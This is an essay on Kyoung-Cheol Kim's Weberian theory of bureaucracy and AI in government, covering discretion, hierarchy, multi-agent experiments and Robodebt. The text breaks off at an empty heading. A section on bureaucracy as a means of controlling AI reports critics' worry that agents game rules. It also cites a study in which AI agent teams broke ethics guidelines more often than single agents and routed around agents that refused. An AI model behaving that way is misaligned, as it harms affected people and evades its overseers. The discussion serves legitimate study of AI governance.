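# Kyoung-Cheol Kim on Weber's theory of bureaucracy and AI in government

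## Kim's work and the theory of bureaucracy behind it

Kyoung-cheol (Casey) Kim is a scholar of public administration at the University of Central Florida who studies AI systems as decision-makers inside government organizations. Kim holds that government will remain a bureaucracy, meaning an organization of specialised offices with a hierarchy and written rules, even when AI agents do much of the work. In Kim's view, agents will also still have discretion, meaning room to decide for themselves where rules and orders don't settle the matter, though who exercises it may change. The pressing questions then become who controls the top of the hierarchy and who is accountable for what the machines decide.

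Kim developed most of this with others, chiefly Justin Bullock, Hsini Huang and Matthew Young. The much older theory behind it comes from the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) and from Herbert Simon, an American scholar of administration who later helped found artificial intelligence as a field.

### Career and publications

According to a *Curriculum Vitae* dated July 2025, Kim earned a first degree (2010) and a master's (2016) in public administration from Konkuk University in Seoul, a second master's from Texas A&M University (2019) and a doctorate from the University of Georgia (2024), and has held the post in Florida since 2025. Between the Konkuk degrees, Kim worked for about a year as an aide to a Marine Corps general in South Korea's Ministry of National Defense. On the university's website, Kim lists bureaucracy, motivation and institutional analysis as research interests,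 with a focus on how AI in government changes the people and organizations around it.

The work on AI begins with "Creation of Artificial Bureaucrats" (2020), a conference paper by Bullock and Kim. In this literature, an artificial bureaucrat is an AI system that fills a role a human official would otherwise hold. In June 2021 Kim posted a short version of the argument on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI safety, as *Reflection of Hierarchical Relationship via Nuanced Conditioning of Game Theory Approach*. Kim was responding to Google research that treated the parts of a computation as players in a game. He objected that members of an organization, unlike players in a game, often cannot all revise their rules as equals.

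Two joint articles came out the same year. "Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Evil", by Young, Johannes Himmelreich, Bullock and Kim, is about serious harm done by people who do their administrative jobs properly and do not see the harm as wrong. It won a best-article award from the Public Management Research Association. Huang, Kim, Bullock and Young reported an experiment on how managers and staff judge AI tools.

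"Machine Intelligence, Bureaucracy, and Human Control" followed in 2022. Bullock, Huang and Kim are listed alphabetically, with Kim as corresponding author, so the order of names doesn't show who led the work. Bullock, Huang and colleagues (2022) used Weber and Simon to identify dangers such as a shrinking range of tasks for human officials and a loss of control by human managers in *The Challenge of AI Governance for Public Organizations*, a chapter of the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*.

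Kim's dissertation, *Essays on Technology, Innovation, and Government* (2024), is the best place to find Kim's own views, separate from those shared with coauthors. It contains three essays, one on new technology in US federal agencies and two on how employees respond to AI. By July 2025, the first two were under review as articles, and Kim was preparing the third and several joint papers for submission. The dissertation is therefore the latest full statement of the theory.

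### Weber's ideal type

Weber's account of bureaucracy appeared after his death, in *Economy and Society*. Weber (1921), in *Bureaucracy*, a chapter of that book, gave these as the marks of modern officialdom:

- Laws or regulations assign each office fixed duties and limit the powers that go with them.
- Offices form a hierarchy in which the higher supervise the lower, and people can appeal from a lower office to a higher one.
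- Officials work from written files, and keep public money and equipment apart from their own.
- The work presupposes thorough, expert training.
- The job takes the official's full working capacity.
- General rules, which officials can learn, govern how they handle their business.

Weber found all of this in large private firms as well as in the state. He added that each office has its own competence and that a higher office cannot simply take over the business of a lower one, which makes a bureaucracy different from a machine with one operator.

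The list rests on Weber's theory of why people obey. He distinguished three grounds for accepting someone's rule: belief in long-standing tradition, in a leader's exceptional qualities, and in the legality of the orders and of the appointment of those who give them. Bureaucracy is the purest form of legal authority, which Weber also called rational, and this is the source of Kim's phrase "rational authority." Officials obey a legal order and owe no personal loyalty to their superiors.

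*Beamte* is Weber's word for a trained official in a bureaucracy. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, reproduce his ten requirements for the role. The Beamte is a free person who owes obedience only in official matters. He has a fixed place in the hierarchy and a defined sphere of competence, and he works under a contract. His superiors appoint him for his qualifications, ideally after an examination. He draws a fixed salary, usually with a pension, and may resign. The office is his main occupation and offers a career with promotion. He owns neither the post nor the means of doing the work, and he submits to strict and uniform discipline.

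The official is also supposed to be impersonal. Weber wrote that bureaucracy "develops the more perfectly, the more it is 'dehumanized'", by which he meant removing love, hatred and other incalculable feelings from official business. Bullock and colleagues use the same word for one of the dangers of AI in public organizations.

Weber was describing an ideal type, not giving advice. A scholar builds an ideal type by exaggerating certain features of a thing until they form a pure and consistent picture. The scholar then compares real cases with that picture to see where they differ. Weber said plainly that nobody would find the pure form in reality. Sager and Rosser complain that later scholars kept mistaking the ideal type for a description of actual offices or for a recommendation. Kim comes close to treating it as a recommendation when writing that, for Weber, work "should be impersonal".

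Sager and Rosser go further: they want the model read as part of a great historical work, and they do not think it should guide the study or design of administration in this century. This conflicts with Kim's whole project, which uses the model to study present-day administration. The objection has some force, but it doesn't defeat the project, because Kim needs only a couple of Weber's features, taken as general claims about how organizations work. Such claims can be true or false of an agency in 2026 whatever Weber was doing in 1914, but they need support beyond Weber's authority.

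### Two principles, and what Simon said about them

Kim keeps two features, specialization of jobs and hierarchical transfer of authority. Specialization means that each member of an organization takes the tasks in which they have a comparative advantage. Hierarchical transfer means that those at the top set goals, and the authority to pursue them passes down through the ranks and spreads across each rank. Managers connect the two by coordinating the flows of authority up, down and sideways, a role that Kim regards as important but secondary. Kim calls the two features together the scientific principle of organization and applies it to both public agencies and private firms.

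For this Kim cites Simon, who, on Kim's reading, took the principles of specialization and hierarchy from Weber and endorsed them. But in the article cited, *The Proverbs of Administration*, Simon (1946) never mentions Weber, and he puts the two principles first in a list of "accepted" ones that he goes on to attack. He argues that such principles are like proverbs, which come in contradictory pairs. Under the principle of specialization, a health department could assign each nurse to do all the nursing in one district, or it could have one nurse examine schoolchildren and another visit tuberculosis patients. Both plans specialize, one by place and the other by function, so the principle doesn't help the department choose between them.

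Simon found a similar problem with hierarchy. If everyone must have exactly one boss, an accountant who works under an educator in a school department can't take orders on accounting from the finance department, and the organization loses expertise. Simon thought that real organizations mostly give up the single boss, and that unity of command in the strict sense had never existed anywhere. *Herbert Simon’s theories of organizations* (2019), a commentary, also presents him as sceptical of these rules.

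Still, Simon's article contains much of what Kim wants. Simon called specialization "an inevitable characteristic of all group effort", because two people are always doing different things. He explained authority as a way of assigning each decision to whoever can make it most expertly. A fireman, for example, does not choose between a hose and an extinguisher, because his officers have already chosen for him. Simon also thought almost everything in the old principles was worth keeping as criteria for describing and diagnosing organizations.

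So Simon supports the claim that work is divided and that authority helps to join it up again, but not a law about what structure must result. This limits how much Kim can get from the first principle in particular. If specialization means only that different agents do different things, it will hold for any group of AI agents, so we can infer little from it about whether the group will look like a government department.

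Kim has a better source on hierarchy in Simon's later book *The Sciences of the Artificial*, where Simon argues that complex systems tend to be hierarchical. But the examples Kim reports from it include atoms, the organs and cells of the body, and books. These are hierarchies in the sense that they have parts nested inside larger parts, as chapters are in a book. A chain of command is a different kind of hierarchy, and getting from one to the other requires an argument.

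### Limited minds and conditional obedience

Simon was less interested in the offices Weber described than in the people who hold them and why they so often fall short of the best decision. In the 1946 article he named three limits on any member of an organization: skills and habits, values and loyalties, and knowledge of what bears on the job. He later developed this into the theory of bounded rationality, which holds that decision-makers lack the information, time and computing power to examine every option, so they settle for one that is good enough. Simon called this "satisficing". Bullock and Kim apply the idea to machines as well, and their argument that organizations will survive depends on it.

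The other addition concerns obedience. Simon said that subordinates accept authority whenever they let another person's decision guide their behaviour, whatever they think of its merits. Chester Barnard, an American executive who wrote on management, argued that each subordinate has a "zone of indifference", a range of orders they will follow without asking whether they agree. A caseworker might switch to a new form without question but refuse to backdate a file. Simon adopted the concept. As Kim explains it, people accept an order when its demands roughly match what they get in return, which can be pay or something less tangible, such as a good relationship with a supervisor.

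Kim's own contribution is to combine ideas from Weber and Simon. Kim uses "institutional rationality", after Weber, for the order that codified rules and laws give an organization, and "behavioral rationality", after Simon, for the bounded decisions of the individuals who carry out its tasks. In this account, an organization works to the extent that its orders are specific and the people who carry them out find their interests satisfied. Discretion appears where the two kinds of rationality do not fit together.

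Bounded rationality applies to AI systems too, since computers also run short of data and time. The zone of indifference is harder to transfer, because software has no salary or career to weigh against an order. In a reply to Bullock under the forum post, Kim agrees that authority is a cognitive phenomenon for humans and differs from the way machines handle information. In the dissertation, Kim accordingly applies Barnard's idea to employees, arguing that they will adopt AI when they expect it to benefit both themselves and the organization.

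### AI as a member of the organization

The rest of Kim's position depends on the further claim that AI differs from earlier office technology because it makes decisions itself. Typewriters, databases and spreadsheets changed office work a great deal, but humans still made the decisions. Simon taught that decision-making is the core of administration. If so, a system that makes decisions inside an agency is taking part in administration, and we can ask the same questions about it as about any official: what its job is, whose orders it works under, and how much it decides for itself. The forum post's term for such a system is "novel decision-making agent".

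Simon's definition of authority makes the step more plausible, because an official who follows a program's recommendation without judging its merits has accepted authority in Simon's sense. Drawing on management research, Kim similarly points out that an automated system's outputs can become explicit or implicit rules for the employees who act on them.

Kim's argument is weakest where it separates agents from tools. A payroll program also "decides", in a sense, what to pay each clerk. Kim answers that programmers and users substantially control what ordinary automated tools do, whereas an AI system derives its decisions from patterns in data. Kim then distinguishes "basic AI", which relies on supervised learning, from "advanced AI", with generative AI as the main example. In supervised learning, people supply labelled examples and keep a good deal of control, while advanced AI learns with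 much less human involvement. But Kim also offers the expert system as a typical case of basic AI, and people have traditionally written the rules of expert systems by hand, much as they would for payroll. The difference between agents and tools therefore looks like one of degree, and the case for treating AI as a member of the organization is far stronger for advanced AI.

It is also a premise rather than a finding. Kim's two essays on AI measure how employees perceive it, and Kim says in a footnote that the second essay does not directly address AI as an autonomous decision-maker.

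Membership also doesn't make an AI system a Beamte in Weber's full sense. Software can have a defined competence and a place in a hierarchy, pass a test before appointment, and not own its post, but it cannot be a free person under contract who might resign. That difference matters most when something goes wrong. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, warn that real or perceived agency in AI might create "ethics sinks", arrangements in which responsibility is lost, though they blame the organization's design for this and deny that AI makes it inevitable. Kim's AI is an agent only in the sense that it makes decisions. As Kim describes present practice, the human users alone are responsible for the outcome.

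## Why AI agents would still need an organization and a hierarchy

In "Creation of Artificial Bureaucrats", Bullock and Kim based their prediction that bureaucracy will survive AI on capacity. However capable one AI system becomes, some jobs will be too large for it, and once several agents share a job, something has to organize them. As Kim's forum post restates the argument, it runs roughly like this:

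1. Under current physical laws, no single entity can process every piece of information completely and at once.
2. So no single entity can solve every problem alone. Several must share the work, and each takes on specialised tasks.
3. The separate tasks add up to a shared goal only if the agents communicate and coordinate.
4. Coordination works through authority, which passes down the ranks and across them, and through rules.
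5. Specialised tasks, ranks and rules make a bureaucracy, so bureaucracy survives AI.

The first step, that no AI agent can process all information, applies bounded rationality to machines and is hard to deny. But it isn't enough to establish the second step, that agents therefore need an organization. A shopkeeper can't process all information either, yet can run a shop alone because the job is small enough for one person. Whether a job needs an organization depends on whether it exceeds what one agent can do, and AI keeps raising that limit. Governments will probably always have some jobs that are too big for a single system. Even so, we can infer little from the argument about how many organizations will remain or how many humans will work in them.

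### Who takes which task

Kim argues for keeping humans on the grounds that they could have "comparative superiority" in some tasks, depending on how complex and uncertain the work is. The phrase does not distinguish between being better than AI at certain tasks, which may stop being true of humans, and comparative advantage in the economist's sense, which humans can have even when AI is better at everything.

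Some invented numbers illustrate the second idea. Suppose that in an hour an AI can clear 100 routine benefit claims or 10 contested ones, while a human caseworker can clear 5 routine claims or 4 contested ones. The AI is faster at both. But for each contested claim it takes, it gives up 10 routine claims, while the human gives up only 1.25. So the human should take the contested claims. In one hour the pair then clear 100 routine claims and 4 contested ones. If the AI took those 4 contested claims instead, it would spend 24 minutes on them and clear 60 routine claims in the rest of the hour. The human would clear another 5, for a total of 65 routine claims instead of 100.

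This works only while the AI's time is scarce. Suppose 1,000 routine claims and 40 contested ones arrive each day. The AI needs ten hours for the routine claims and four for the contested ones, so if it runs around the clock, it can clear them all with ten hours to spare. It no longer has to leave a routine claim undone to take a contested one. The same is true if the agency can cheaply start a second copy of the AI. If the work is equally good, the choice then depends on price. A human needs two and a half hours for the contested claims that the AI clears in one, so at a wage of $30 an hour, the human is cheaper only if the AI costs more than $75 an hour.

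Bullock has since written about this situation without Kim. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or beats the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They write that AGI would increase AI's comparative advantage in "essentially all domains" of government work, which can't be right in the economist's sense because nobody can have a comparative advantage in everything. But they add that AGI may have an absolute advantage in scale, cost and quality, and an AI that is both cheaper and better would put the caseworker out of a job. They conclude that agencies would by default give most tasks to artificial bureaucrats.

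They also expect the division of labour that Bullock and Kim described in 2020 to shift. At first, humans might contribute intuition and a sense of context while AI handles the data. As AI agents pick up unwritten knowledge from working with people, humans would move towards directing them, checking their output and choosing goals. Some work, such as in-person welfare assessments and delicate diplomacy, might stay with humans. They borrow the term "nostalgic" jobs from the economists Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs for roles that survive because people prefer a human to decide. This is a stronger reason for keeping humans than comparative advantage, because claimants who want a person to hear their appeals would still want one if computing became cheaper.

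An agency with no human caseworkers could still be a bureaucracy, so Kim's conclusion might hold. Bullock and colleagues describe two forms such an agency could take. In one, trained AI agents fill the posts of a Weberian agency. In the other, a single vast system runs copies of itself in parallel, shares information among them and reroutes work as needed. They think the second would move even further from Weber's ranks and proper channels.

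In the second future, the copies still divide the work and need to coordinate, so the first three of the five steps hold. The fourth step, from coordination to authority, needs separate support. Identical copies have no comparative advantage over each other and any of them can take any job, so it isn't obvious why one should be another's boss. The 2025 paper also raises the possibility that "AI-native" organizations, with hundreds or thousands of agents, will outcompete traditional hierarchies.

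### From coordination to hierarchy

People often coordinate without a boss, for instance by trading or by reading each other's notes. Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can do the same.

The most vivid evidence for Kim's view comes from Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how the company ran hundreds of agents on a single project. At first the agents had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file, which each had to lock while using it. Twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three. Cursor then replaced the locks, but the agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the whole project. Cursor had more success when it divided the agents into planners, who create tasks, and workers, who carry them out, with a judge that decides at the end of each cycle whether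 to continue. In about a week, a team organized this way wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser. But Cursor also dropped a quality-control role because it created more bottlenecks than it solved, and Lin concludes that the right amount of structure is "somewhere in the middle".

Controlled comparisons have had conflicting results. In *OrgAgent* (2026), a company-style hierarchy of agents generally did better than a flat team or a single agent on reasoning tasks. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, found the opposite on a more open-ended task. For each of 43 laptops, a flat team and a hierarchical team, each with five agents, wrote a business report. Both teams had the same roles, worker instructions, tools and data, but only the hierarchical team's manager could send work back and require a revision, up to twice per report.

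The flat teams' reports scored higher for usefulness, at 4.72 out of 5 against 4.62, and were also clearer. The judges were language models, and the gaps are small. The gaps arose during revision. The hierarchical teams' first drafts were as good as the flat teams' reports, but after revision the hierarchical reports contained 53% more hedging words such as "may" and "could". Agachan and colleagues infer that authority helps when the manager can verify the work and hurts when the manager can only give feedback. Their data support only the claim that it hurts, because both kinds of team did about equally well on the technical specifications, the one part of the report that anyone could check.

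Kim should note that the flat teams were still organized, with specialised roles, a fixed order of work and a manager who passed the work along. They had everything in the first three steps of the argument and did better without the fourth. The capability of the agents may matter too. In the 25,000-task experiment of *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), a hybrid arrangement beat a central coordinator by 14% and, in a pilot, beat full decentralization by 44%. With weaker models, self-organization lost its advantage and a fixed structure helped.

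The evidence from the largest agent teams is less clear. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that roughly 10,000 agents solved this famous problem about fluid flow. Agents could communicate within their own group, while people set the problems, moved agents between problems and used another AI tool to pass insights from group to group. The account mentions no ranks among the agents.

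Hierarchy therefore looks more like a remedy for particular failures, such as agents that shirk hard tasks, than a necessary result of dividing work. A weaker version of Kim's claim fits this evidence well enough. Kim does write that the principles apply universally "to some degree", and that agents may start or change task assignments from below as well as from above. Government also has a reason for ranks unrelated to capacity, because the law makes officials answer to superiors and, through them, to elected politicians.

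### EigenGame and the ranking of players

Kim criticized Google's research on EigenGame, a method described in a blog post by McWilliams, Gemp and Vernade (2021), *Game theory as an engine for large-scale data analysis*. Kim argued that game theory treats agents as equals, while organizations rank them.

EigenGame is a way of doing principal component analysis, a standard technique for summarising data with many variables. The technique finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are the principal components. Gemp, McWilliams and colleagues (2020), in *EigenGame*, turned the search for them into a game. Each player controls one vector, an arrow of length one, and tries to maximise a score, or utility:

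$$U_i = w_i^{\mathsf T} M w_i - \sum_{k=1}^{i-1} \frac{(w_i^{\mathsf T} M w_k)^2}{w_k^{\mathsf T} M w_k}$$

Here $U_i$ is player $i$'s utility, $w_i$ is that player's vector, and $M = X^{\mathsf T}X$ is a matrix computed from the data $X$. The first term measures how much variation the vector captures. The sum penalizes overlap with the vectors of lower-numbered players (1 to $i-1$). Player 1 therefore has no penalty, player 2 is penalized for overlap with player 1, and player 3 is penalized for overlap with players 1 and 2.

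Suppose data has three perpendicular directions with variation 3, 2 and 1. Player 1 chooses the first direction and scores 3. If player 2 chooses the same direction, it earns 3 but loses 3²/3 = 3 to a penalty, so it scores 0. If it chooses the second direction instead, it scores 2. Player 1 scores 3 in both cases, so player 2 has to avoid player 1's direction, while player 1 can ignore what the others choose.

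These players are not equals. The blog post Kim was answering includes the sentence "We also establish a hierarchy", and the paper describes the utilities as enforcing a strict hierarchy. Gemp and colleagues considered a symmetrical version, which penalizes every player for overlap with every other, but rejected it because it ignores the natural order of the components. When they removed the ordering in a test with fifty components, the method found at most one of them.

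Kim's criticism does work if we restate it in terms of command. In EigenGame, Player 1 outranks the others but can't give them orders. The researchers wrote every player's utility before the game started, and no player can change another's, whereas a manager can change what a subordinate is supposed to do. Other games in game theory do include this power. Economists have long used games between a "principal" and an "agent" to study how a boss sets terms for a worker with different interests.

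EigenGame also has some of the problems of human hierarchies. Its players start from random positions, so a low-ranked player may begin closer to the first component than player 1 does and still have to leave it to player 1. Errors also spread from higher-ranked players to lower-ranked ones, because the lower players adjust to the positions of the higher ones.

Kim took one more idea from the blog post, where McWilliams and colleagues place approaches to machine learning along a continuum. Kim matches each of them with a kind of organization:

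| Approach to machine learning | What guides the system | Kim's counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | One utility | Perfect centralization, as in Weber's ideal type |
| Game theory | A utility for each agent | Realistic bureaucracy, where agents have discretion |
| Hebbian learning, modelled on how neurons adapt | Rules for updating, with no utility | Perfect decentralization, or egalitarianism |

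The middle row is useful because real agencies lie somewhere between total control and none, but the end rows fit badly. Weber gave each office its own area of authority, which superiors couldn't simply take over, so his ideal type isn't perfectly centralized. A system that follows set rules without any stated goal sounds more like a caricature of bureaucracy than a community of equals. The machine-learning continuum is about how many goals the designers write down, whereas Kim's is about who is in charge.

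### Bureaucracy as a way to control AI

Kim predicts that bureaucracy will persist. Kim's forum post cites a 2021 LessWrong proposal in which Bullock goes further and suggests that bureaucracy could help keep AI safe. Bullock calls the proposed arrangement the Ideal Bureaucratic Structure and claims that no other is as good at directing groups of intelligent agents towards common goals. Its members would include machine Beamte, AI systems that hold defined posts in a hierarchy under democratic control. They would need training and certification for their posts, and incentives would keep them acting as trained. They would gain influence only when a higher authority promoted them.

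Bureaucracy appeals partly because it doesn't depend on any particular official. Bullock connected this to the AI researcher Andrew Critch's idea of a "robust agent-agnostic process", which tends to play out the same way whoever carries out each step. Critch had used the idea to describe dangers, such as an economy of AI systems that drifts towards human extinction without any one system intending it. Bullock hoped that people could deliberately build a safe process of this kind.

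The post includes a passage from a draft by Bullock and a co-author, who propose to examine how well humans and machines could fill the role of Beamte. The claim about safety is Bullock's own. Kim's post draws its lessons for AI development "assuming that the control condition is secured", which is what Bullock was trying to achieve.

Several readers objected. One pointed out that bureaucracies are notorious for Goodhart effects, in which people pursue the measure of success at the expense of the goal behind it. For example, managers work towards their own promotion or make their department look good at the organization's expense. This reader proposed that a method for aligning AI should at least have been able to align Robert Moses, the New York official who manipulated the city's bureaucracy so well that he gained great power, which he used to help some residents and harm others.

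Bullock accepted much of this, but replied that many failures of bureaucracy come from limits on information and communication, which AI might greatly reduce. Bullock was imagining gradual progress, with many narrow AI systems working on different parts of a task. The reader was worried about superintelligence, and Bullock conceded that it wasn't yet clear how the structure could help there. The contributions Bullock could see repeated arguments that others had already made.

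The concession was right, and the reply about information doesn't really deal with Moses even for weaker systems. Better information helps a supervisor catch an agent that games the rules, but it also helps the agent find rules worth gaming.

Another objection was that bureaucracies become rigid. They add rules more readily than they repeal them, until nobody inside can change anything, and then a competitor or a revolution replaces them. A bureaucracy of AIs that nobody could overthrow might therefore freeze human development at whatever level it had reached. Bullock thought that AIs could avoid this with a more flexible structure, perhaps one in which they cast weighted votes. The critic answered that this depends on how fast the work of reform grows as rules are added. Checking each pair of 40 rules for conflicts takes 780 checks, but checking every possible combination takes about a trillion,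 and each new rule doubles that number. If reform requires checking every combination, AI would also get stuck beyond some point.

In reply to a different reader, Bullock suggested that we might want to deny machine agents this kind of flexibility, giving up some of the benefits of adaptation to keep them controllable. That is a reasonable trade, but it undercuts the answer about ossification, because machine Beamte that can't vote to change their own structure must keep the rules they have.

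Some researchers still hope to make AI agents safe through the way they are organized. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) argues that a group of AI agents can be reliable even if its members are not, as long as the designers separate duties and control which information each agent can see.

Dividing up the work is not enough, however, and may do harm. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 business and software tasks, each with an ethical problem, to single agents and to teams built on the same model. The teams did better on the business goals but worse on the behaviour guidelines that the model's developer had trained it to follow. In the consulting tasks with one of the models, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams for ethics on a seven-point scale, or 2.27 points higher when the researchers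 excluded cases where an agent had refused the job.

Shen and colleagues attribute much of the gap to specialization. Agents with a narrow piece of the problem overlooked ethical limits that applied to the whole, and adding simple reviews didn't close the gap. It also didn't help much when some agents refused to work on a proposal on ethical grounds, because the others stopped emailing them and carried on.

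## How discretion moves from front-line staff to system designers

Kim thinks no organization can get rid of discretion, because rules are abstract and cases vary, so officials always have to decide some things that the rules leave open. In the dissertation, Kim traces discretion to a "functional dislocation" between institutional rationality (the codified rules) and behavioral rationality (the people who apply them). How officials use their discretion depends on their attitudes and professional standards. Without such standards, they may neglect the task or use their freedom for their own satisfaction.

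Kim's forum post adds a more practical source of discretion. Those at the top lack the time and resources to decide everything, so they delegate, and people in some lower positions end up with the final say.

### Why AI would have discretion too

All of this can apply to an AI agent as well as a human one. Kim criticizes many AI scholars for seeing AI as a "completely value-neutral computer" and treating discretion as a problem only for human officials. Kim argues that every agent in an organization has discretion unless the top controls that agent completely or a single entity does all the work. Suppose a benefits agency requires claimants to make a "reasonable effort" to find work but doesn't define the phrase. An AI that rules on claims has to decide how much effort is enough, and its standard will be strict or lenient whether or not anyone intended that.

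The dissertation also adopts a measure of discretion from Bullock and Kim's 2020 paper, the gap between what a controller expects an agent to do and what the agent does. To close the gap, the controller would need to obtain and process all the relevant information at once, which bounded rationality rules out. This definition is easy to apply to machines, but such a gap isn't the same as room to decide. A program with a bug departs from expectations without deciding anything, and a caseworker who settles an open question exactly as the boss expected has used discretion but left no gap. Kim's argument against neutrality works better with the ordinary idea of discretion as room to decide.

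Vredenburgh (2023), in *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, similarly argues that AI in public administration is often more like a street-level bureaucrat than a neutral tool. A street-level bureaucrat is a front-line public employee, such as a caseworker or police officer, who decides individual cases. Vredenburgh adds that these systems often act as indifferent bureaucrats and can make the moral dispositions within an agency too uniform. A claimant who meets an unsympathetic caseworker may fare better with a different one, but has no such alternative if one model handles every claim.

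### From the front desk to the software

Kim's theory explains why discretion survives automation, but not who ends up with it. The best-known answer is in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), in which the Dutch scholars Bovens and Zouridis studied large agencies that process masses of individual cases. In a street-level bureaucracy, the officials who meet citizens make many of the important choices. In a screen-level bureaucracy, they still deal with citizens but fill in fixed electronic forms and follow digital decision trees. In a system-level bureaucracy, software decides the cases, and the key people are system analysts and software designers.

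One example is the Dutch student grant system. Officials used to have wide discretion over who got a grant and how much. If a student's parents ran a small shop and kept poor accounts, officials estimated the family's income. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Once, the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. The department began to mechanize in the mid-1960s, and as computers took over more of the work, it had to turn more of the assessment into formal rules.

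Bovens and Zouridis thought computers had made the application of the law almost perfect. But the system's designers still had to decide what the software would count as income, and their decision now applied to every student. Bovens and Zouridis therefore asked how a constitutional state could control the designers' discretion.

Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. A woman works for half the year, earning $2,000 a fortnight, and claims the benefit in the other 13 fortnights. A caseworker who reads her payslips can see that she was entitled to the full $600 each time. If an employer paid her late and the wages arrived in a fortnight when she did no work, the caseworker might also have to decide which fortnight they belong to.

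Now suppose the agency replaces the caseworker with a program that has only her annual income of $26,000. The program spreads this over 26 fortnights and treats her as earning $1,000 in each. On that basis, she was entitled to only $200 in each of the 13 fortnights when she received $600, so the program bills her $400 for each, or $5,200 in total, although she owes nothing. The program has no discretion, since it only does arithmetic. Whoever designed the scheme decided to use annual figures, to assume steady earnings, and to treat the result as a debt unless the claimant could disprove it.

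Australia did something very similar in its Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019 and led to a Royal Commission that reported in 2023. The scheme spread people's annual income from tax records evenly across fortnights, compared the result with what they had reported to the benefits agency, and left them to explain any discrepancy or repay. The Commission found the scheme neither fair nor legal. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income this way didn't fit social security law. Robodebt was simple automation rather than AI, and Kim does not use it as an example. The case also suggests that "designers" is too narrow a word for those who gain discretion, because the decisive choice to rely on averages lay with senior officials and ministers more than with programmers.

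### How much of this is Kim's claim

The claim that system designers gain the discretion that front-line staff lose goes back to Bovens and Zouridis, whose 2002 article is not in the bibliography of Kim's dissertation. Kim claims less about this shift. In both the forum post and the dissertation, Kim argues that discretion persists and that AI can hold it. In the forum post, Kim also stresses control over the top position and other critical positions. Kim notes in the dissertation that some research suggests automation may reduce the discretion that front-line staff feel they have.

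In *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance* (2019), Kim's coauthors Young, Bullock and Lecy wrote that research had documented a shift from street-level bureaucrats to "systems-level bureaucracies" and that AI was accelerating it. They use "artificial discretion" for cases where AI helps people exercise administrative discretion or exercises it automatically.

Kim locates discretion in the AI system, whereas Bovens and Zouridis locate it in the people who build the system. I think who is right depends on the software.

 

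The designers of the averaging program made every choice in advance. The designers of a model that learns from past cases choose the data, the goal and how many mistakes of each kind to accept, but they can't foresee each decision, so some discretion stays with the system. This fits Kim's distinction between basic and advanced AI. Kim expects employees to see basic AI as having "mid-low" discretion and advanced AI as having more.

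### Which decisions move

Bullock's article "Artificial Intelligence, Discretion, and Bureaucracy" (2019), which Kim cites, sorts tasks by their complexity and uncertainty. Renewing a parking permit is low on both, while deciding whether a child is safe at home is high. Summarizing this line of work in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, Goldsmith and Yang (2025) say that AI reduces discretion in routine tasks but can help people make better decisions in complex cases.

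The boundary moves as AI improves, so the sorting can't permanently settle which tasks humans will keep. The sorting also requires discretion. The case of the woman with irregular earnings looks routine if her file contains only an annual income, but difficult if it contains her payslips. An agency that automates its "routine" cases may therefore misjudge hers before any caseworker sees it.

### The survey of federal employees

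Kim's main empirical work on discretion is the dissertation's first essay, which starts from a dispute between two political scientists in the 1930s and 1940s. Carl Friedrich argued that officials act responsibly when they have suitable discretion and use it well. Herman Finer wanted laws and political institutions to limit discretion, so that officials would be accountable to the public. Kim hoped to make progress on the dispute by studying the internal workings of organizations.

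The data come from the 2016 Merit Principles Survey, which a federal agency, the Merit Systems Protection Board, conducted among employees of 24 major departments and agencies. It has about 14,000 responses. The outcome is how satisfied employees were, on a five-point scale, with their opportunity to use innovative technology or tools. Kim used two main explanatory measures:

- **Order specification** averages two answers, on whether the job makes good use of the employee's skills and whether the employee knows what the job requires.
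- **Interest satisfaction** averages satisfaction with rewards and recognition, with the direct supervisor, and with the managers above.

Kim analysed the answers with an ordered probit model, which suits outcomes that have an order but no exact distances between them. The model assumes that each employee has an unobserved satisfaction score:

$$y^* = 0.315\,O + 0.317\,S + \text{controls} + \varepsilon$$

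Here $O$ is order specification, $S$ is interest satisfaction and $\varepsilon$ is random variation with a standard deviation of one. The controls are age, education, managerial status and agency. Employees answer "very satisfied" if their score is above 3.224, and give one of the top two answers if it is above 2.108.

An employee who scores 4 on both measures, with the controls at zero, has about a 24% chance of being "very satisfied". If order specification rises to 5, the chance rises to about 35%. The effects of both measures are statistically significant, and they remain so, at 0.293 and 0.266, when Kim adds employees' satisfaction with public support for their agency's mission and with public perception of its performance. Kim had predicted that these two political factors would reduce satisfaction with the opportunity to use new tools, but both were associated with higher satisfaction.

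Kim then draws bolder conclusions from graphs of the probability of each answer, but they don't hold up. The model gives the probabilities that a single employee will choose each of the five answers, while Kim treats the answers as five types of employee, from the least to the most innovative. On Kim's reading, clearer orders encourage innovative employees and discourage the rest, and it would seem strange that the most innovative employees come second in their use of innovation. But the probabilities add up to 100%, so if the top answers become more likely, others must become less likely. The highest answer comes second because more people are satisfied than very satisfied. In the example above, it has a probability of 24%, compared with 42% for the second-highest answer.

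Kim relies on the same graphs to judge between Friedrich and Finer, concluding that legal and political control works better for most employees, while concern for an agency's reputation works better for the most innovative. The survey can't support this conclusion. It didn't measure discretion either, and Kim says in a footnote that the essay takes as given the theory of where discretion comes from.

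It remains plausible that federal employees who have clear, suitable jobs and feel well treated are also more satisfied with their access to new tools. This is a correlation, and contented employees may simply give higher ratings to everything. The question, from 2016, was about satisfaction with innovative technology in general rather than its use, so the answers provide almost no evidence about how much discretion an AI system has or whether designers have taken that discretion from caseworkers.

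### A less simple shift

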